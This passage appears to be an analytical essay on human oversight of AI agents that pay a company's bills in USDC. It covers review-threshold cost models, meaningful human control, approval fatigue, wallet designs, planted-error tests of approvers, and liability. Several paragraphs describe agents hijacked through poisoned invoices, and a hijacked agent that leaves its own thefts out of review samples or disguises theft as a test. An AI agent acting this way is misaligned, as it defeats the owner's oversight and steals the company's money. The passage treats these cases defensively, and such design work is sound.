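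Darapaneni and colleagues reach a different result because their reviewer doesn't tire. They let *a* be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *h* the expected harm from one such action, *k* the cost of a review, and *β* a measure of how errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. The average cost of an action is then

*k*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

If *h* is larger than *k*, the company should review everything. If *h* is smaller, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*k* − *h*) / (2*βh*), capped at 100%. With *β* at 1.5, this is about 78% when the harm is 0.3 times the cost of a review, and 8% when it is 0.8 times. Errors that spread therefore justify more review than the company's formula gives, while tired reviewers justify less. Nobody has measured *β* for a working agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

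### What the models leave out

All these models add up average losses, so they don't account for how much damage a single loss would do. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $3,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $300,000 both cost $3 on average, but the company could absorb the first loss, while the second would empty its account. An approval limit of $14,700 might be right on average and still let the agent lose the month's wages in one payment.

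The daily cap is a better tool for this, because the owner can base it on the largest loss the company could survive. If that is $50,000, and nobody checks the account between Friday evening and Monday morning, the cap can't exceed about $16,700. This is less than the $19,000 the agent normally spends on small bills. The owner could set a lower cap for weekends, or have somebody check the account every day, which would allow a cap of $50,000.

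The formula also assumes that a payment's amount is unrelated to whether it is wrong. This is reasonable for mistakes, but a thief who knows that the limit is $2,500 will ask for $2,400. Payments just below the limit then become more suspicious than payments just above it. If the limit is stored in a smart account, anyone can read it.

The company could respond by sending a random sample of small payments to the bookkeeper. If she reviewed one in 20, she would have about five more requests a day. If a thief took $25,000 in 25 payments, there would be a 72% chance that she reviewed at least one of them, and a 64% chance that she caught one if she caught 80% of the thefts she reviewed. Some of the money would already be gone, but she could stop the rest. The wallet has to choose the sample, because a hijacked agent would leave out its own thefts.

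Finally, the harm a transaction does may have little to do with its amount. The transaction that cost Bybit more than $1.4 billion had an amount of zero. Signing an unlimited allowance moves no money at the time, and a $20 payment to a sanctioned address could cause far more than $20 of legal trouble. An accidental overpayment of $4,200, however, may do little harm if an honest supplier returns it. The company therefore needs to require approval for some kinds of transaction whatever the amount, including new allowances, unfamiliar contracts and changes to the account's owners. Gong recommends enforcing fixed limits close to the wallet, but notes that it takes judgment to decide whether an allowed payee is appropriate. For example, a wallet can check whether a supplier is on the list, but someone at the company has to know if that supplier went out of business last week.

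## How far a human signature keeps people in charge of agent spending

An approval limit determines which payments reach the bookkeeper, but she could sign them all and still have little influence over what the agent does with the company's money. People who debate autonomous weapons have long had a similar worry, that an officer might press a button to approve each attack without knowing enough to refuse. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what the officer would need, besides the button, to have meaningful control.

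### Tracking and tracing

The first of the two proposed conditions, tracking, requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if things were different. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a wallet that compares each payee with the agent's own supplier list can approve the right payments for months without tracking the owner's reasons. For the $4,200 payment, the system meets the condition only if a false invoice or a changed address would have stopped the payment.

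Tracing requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A wallet's developers may likewise know that the signing screen omits the invoice and expect the customer to check it, while the customer's bookkeeper assumes the wallet has checked everything that matters.

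Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some writers on weapons insist that an operator decide on every attack shortly before it happens, while others argue that careful planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control in advance, though they doubt that current military procedures achieve it. By their standard, a well-written spending mandate could keep the owner in control, and a co-signature might not. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since an owner who deliberately uses the agent to pay bribes is fully in control of it.

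### Six tests for a wallet

*Meaningful human control* (2021) treats tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements. For a wallet, they suggest six more specific questions:

- Is the approval necessary? The payment should fail without it, even if someone has hijacked the agent.
- Is it informed? The approver should see the true payee, amount and purpose, and have some way to check them that doesn't depend on the agent.
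- Is it timely? It should come late enough to reflect the relevant facts and early enough to stop the money.
- Can the approver freely refuse?
- Is it attributable? Other people should be able to tell who approved what, and on whose authority.
- Is it revocable? Somebody should be able to withdraw the approval before the money moves, and to end the agent's authority to make further payments.

No wallet can fully guarantee that a human co-signer is free to refuse a payment. If the owner of a business complains whenever a supplier is paid late and never thanks anyone for stopping a payment, the bookkeeper who co-signs has a good reason not to press "Reject". The owner can help by backing reasonable refusals, including those that turn out to be mistaken.

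The EU's AI Act requires similar powers for people who oversee high-risk AI systems. Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that, under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. An agent that pays bills probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so for the company these requirements are a useful checklist rather than a duty. The company would also struggle to meet the requirement on reversing output, since nobody can reverse a settled payment.

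### Five designs compared

The table assumes that a person must approve each payment in the two quorum designs, that the wallet enforces the mandate's limits, and that a delayed payment goes out unless somebody cancels it.

| Test | Software prompt | Provider quorum | On-chain quorum with hardware signer | Advance mandate with limits | Delayed payment with right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
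| Necessary | No, if the agent can reach the key | Yes, unless someone gets around the provider's rules | Yes, unless a module can make the payment | For the limits, but not for each payment | No, silence is enough |
| Informed | Only if the agent's software shows the truth | Only if the provider's page or app shows the truth | About payee and amount, if the device can decode them | About the limits, but not later invoices | Only if someone reads the alert |
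| Timely | Yes | Yes | Yes, but an unused signature may stay valid | Too early for later events | Yes, if the window includes working hours |
| Free to refuse | Not if the agent can pay anyway | Yes | Yes | When signing the mandate | Yes, by acting in time |
| Attributable | Weakly, since software can press the button | To a login, in the provider's records | To a key, on the public ledger | The limits to a person, each payment to the agent | A cancellation to a person, silence to nobody |
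| Revocable | Not once the agent has paid | Until the provider signs | Until the payment executes | For future payments | Until the window closes |

None of the five passes every test. The on-chain quorum does best on necessity and attribution, but the bookkeeper can't tell from it whether the company owes the money. The mandate does poorly on individual payments, although the owner may give one mandate more thought than a hundred invoices.

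The right to cancel fails the first test, but unlike the other designs, it gives people time to undo a payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ranks agents' actions by how easily people can undo them. It classes moving funds as irreversible, but a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible. Adding a delay could therefore improve any of the other four designs, as long as the supplier can wait. An approval button doesn't change what kind of harm is possible, so judged by its actions alone, an agent that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval is riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read.

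### Ledger's case for signing at the moment of payment

In Ledger's *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), Ian Rogers, the company's Chief Human Agency Officer, compares agents with early online card payments. Anyone with a card number could spend the money, so the industry added a check that the real cardholder wanted to make this purchase now. An agent's identity has the same weakness as a card number. It shows which agent made a request but not who told it to, so if a stranger takes over Rogers's agent, the log still shows that his agent made the payment. He concludes that the check should happen when the money moves, on a device the agent can't alter.

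Rogers also advises auditors to ask what the agent proposed, which policy applied, who set the policy, what the device displayed and who signed, rather than rely on the model's explanation of its decision. That explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached the decision.

The article's proposal is less strict than its slogan, "Agents propose. Humans sign", because Ledger's planned Agent Policies would let the agent pay the 95 small bills alone. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has a similar view, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions*. He expects AI to suggest transactions but wants users to confirm large transfers by hand, and wouldn't trust a language model with a multi-million-dollar transaction.

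This is a strong argument for making human approval necessary and attributable, but a weaker one for trusting the quality of that approval. Ledger wants predictable rules to override an unpredictable model, but a person decides whatever the rules don't cover, and people are unpredictable too. The device can prove that someone pressed a button, but not that they phoned the supplier first. The comparison with cards also leaves out that a cardholder can often dispute a bad purchase afterwards, while the company can't dispute a USDC payment. Checking before payment is therefore more important, and a careless approval can lose the company more money.

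### The case for firm limits

Critics of repeated approval point first to the fatigue found in experiments with coding agents. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) argues that once people stop deciding, a confirmation prompt becomes "a logging event with a button on it". Darinor would reserve human review for the actions that could do the most damage and enforce everything else in code. Critics also point to scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects companies to deploy thousands of agents, and few will want to hire enough bookkeepers to review their spending.

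Code can check every transaction without fatigue, and it can do so without processing the text that fools an agent. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* describes a toolkit whose limit checker receives proposed transactions but not the prompts behind them. A poisoned invoice might cause the agent to request 2 ETH, but it can't change the checker's daily limit of 1 ETH. For an agent that works within limits like these, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests that full autonomy, with tested ways of failing safely, may be safer than relying on an unreliable human.

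But a limit checker can't verify that the company owes the money, so it would approve a false $800 invoice from a listed supplier. The limits also hold only if the agent can't get the signing key and use it to pay outside the toolkit.

Somebody also has to choose the limits and update the list of approved suppliers when one changes its address. Firm limits therefore still require human judgment, but at an earlier point.

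### Combining limits with signatures

Baum and colleagues make the fullest argument for combining approval of individual actions with review of overall patterns. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only patterns can catch harm too late. They propose that the person in charge write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what to consider in unclear cases, and when it must ask. Afterwards, that person reads the record and revises the instructions.

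Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting is defensible, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, which she would never have wanted. A payment agent might similarly pay one small supplier last every month because that supplier's contract has no late fee. Every payment would be correct, and the bookkeeper could read each request carefully without noticing the pattern. The owner could notice it by reading the month's payments together.

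Under the combined approach, the company might let the agent pay familiar addresses within a daily cap, require a person's signature for large payments, new addresses and rule changes, and have the owner review the full record each month. Gong similarly argues, from the economics of finance, that agents create value by expanding what people can safely delegate, rather than by having as much autonomy as possible.

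Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written rules and inspection records can give the appearance of control without the substance. Their method also takes regular attention, which a busy owner may not have. Their analysis of responsibility covers one person in charge, while the company has two.

The layers can also weaken one another. The owner might set a generous cap because the bookkeeper checks large payments, and the bookkeeper might approve them quickly because there is a cap. Still, the combined approach seems the best of the three for this company, because code is good at enforcing limits on amounts and addresses, while a person is better placed to know whether the boxes arrived. If nobody can keep up with the reviews, Baum and colleagues' argument implies that the company should wait before giving the agent the work.

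Many participants in this debate have something to sell. Ledger makes hardware signers, and *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. On the other side, Darinor sells security assessments, LambdaClass develops the toolkit it describes, and agent developers gain when customers let agents work without interruption. Baum and colleagues are academics with no obvious product, but their argument is philosophical, and they leave open whether current systems can meet their requirements.

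### Measuring whether approval is real

A company can use its approval logs to test how well its approvers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose first author, Mike Hsu, was acting US Comptroller of the Currency, proposes grading agents partly on these logs. In one tier, a person approves every important action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent belongs in the more autonomous tier, even if its settings require a person's approval.

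A high approval rate by itself is very little help in judging how carefully a bookkeeper checks payments, because nearly all payments are sound. If one in 1,000 is bad, there is a 29% chance that the company's roughly 1,250 large payments in a year include no bad ones. In such a year, a bookkeeper who catches every bad payment and one who approves everything unread would both approve 100% of payments.

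*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests several better measures, including the time people take to approve, measured as a distribution rather than an average. If the bookkeeper approves a payment to a new address in five seconds, the same time she takes for a familiar supplier, she can't be phoning anyone about the new address. A long approval time is weaker evidence that she checked, because she may have opened the request and left her desk.

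The draft also recommends recording how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes. In the company's account, sending a payment back for the agent to redraft is the equivalent of an edit. A rejection rate can also mislead, because the bookkeeper could raise hers by refusing sound payments at random.

Planted errors, which the draft also suggests, avoid this problem if the company compares how often the bookkeeper refuses planted and genuine payments. If she refuses 80% of the planted payments and 2% of the genuine ones, her decisions depend on whether a payment is sound, as tracking requires. If she refuses 10% of each, her review delays payments without separating bad ones from sound ones.

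Catching eight of ten planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 49% to 94%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching 40 of 50 narrows the range to about 67% to 89%, but at one test a week, that takes roughly a year. Even then, the test may overstate the bookkeeper's true catch rate, because one planted error a week would make bad requests nearly 40 times as common, giving the bookkeeper more practice and more reason to look. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real fraud, so they should include changed addresses, duplicate invoices and bills for goods that never arrived, as well as obvious mistakes such as an extra zero.

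The owner should keep the list of test payments where the agent can't read it, because a hijacked agent could otherwise pass off a theft as a test. The tests are also easier to run in a provider's wallet than in an on-chain quorum, because the provider can discard a test payment that somebody approves, while in an on-chain quorum the payment may go through.

If the bookkeeper catches few of the planted errors, the owner should plan for losses as if the agent made the large payments alone, and cap their daily total. She should also repeat the tests after any major change to the agent, because the bookkeeper may check less if a better model makes fewer mistakes.

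### Who answers for a bad payment

Suppose a bookkeeper signs a $4,200 payment to an address that turns out to belong to a thief. The ledger shows her valid signature, the wallet worked as designed, and the address matched the supplier list, so she looks like the only part of the system that failed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same reasoning after the crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilots took the blame. The researcher Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a medical triage category they couldn't check.

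Requiring a bookkeeper's signature can put her in this position while making her appear to be in charge. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountable people need room to use their judgment as well as a reason to fear punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have only the fear of punishment. If the bookkeeper couldn't see the email that changed the address, had no time to phone the supplier and expected a reprimand for any delay, her signature is poor evidence that she was at fault.

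Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. A person who is answerable owes an explanation, and she deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. They hold the person in charge of an agent answerable even when she has done nothing wrong. They consider an objection, taken from the philosopher Shoemaker, that nobody can answer for a harm she had no chance to foresee. They reply that the person in charge had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that kind.

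In the company, the owner had most of those earlier chances. She chose the wallet and could have required a phone call whenever an address changed. The owner should therefore answer for the rules, and the bookkeeper for following them. If the screen showed the wrong payee, the wallet provider has to answer too. According to Baum and colleagues, one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Who pays for the loss is a separate question.

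In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." This distinction applies even when no one steals the money. In her example, an agent has $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is nothing like the one they wanted.

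The company's agent might likewise spend $4,200 on boxes that are the wrong size. The invoice is genuine, the boxes arrive, and the bookkeeper correctly approves the payment. Her signature authorized the payment, but she never reviewed the agent's choice of boxes, and the signing screen gave her no way to. The company should therefore write down what approvers vouch for when they sign. The bookkeeper might confirm that the goods arrived, the amount matches the order, and the payment address belongs to the supplier. Whoever told the agent to buy packaging would remain responsible for what it ordered.

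ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve each payment. Wagman, the founder of Integria AI, thinks this practice won't last and shouldn't. The wallet's terms preserve the usual card dispute protections, which USDC payments lack, so a company paying in USDC has more reason to keep human approval, at least for large payments.

No settled rule determines who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but misjudges what its user wanted. Wagman lists the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the platform and the payment provider as candidates. She suggests deciding in advance, perhaps by assigning the loss to whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses that hadn't adopted chip cards bear certain fraud losses. Under Wagman's suggested test, the company would probably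 bear the loss from a changed address, since a phone call would have prevented it, and the wallet provider would bear the loss from a false display. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment standards will settle this themselves, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. The owner should therefore check what her contracts with the wallet provider and the agent's developer say about such losses before the agent makes its first payment.
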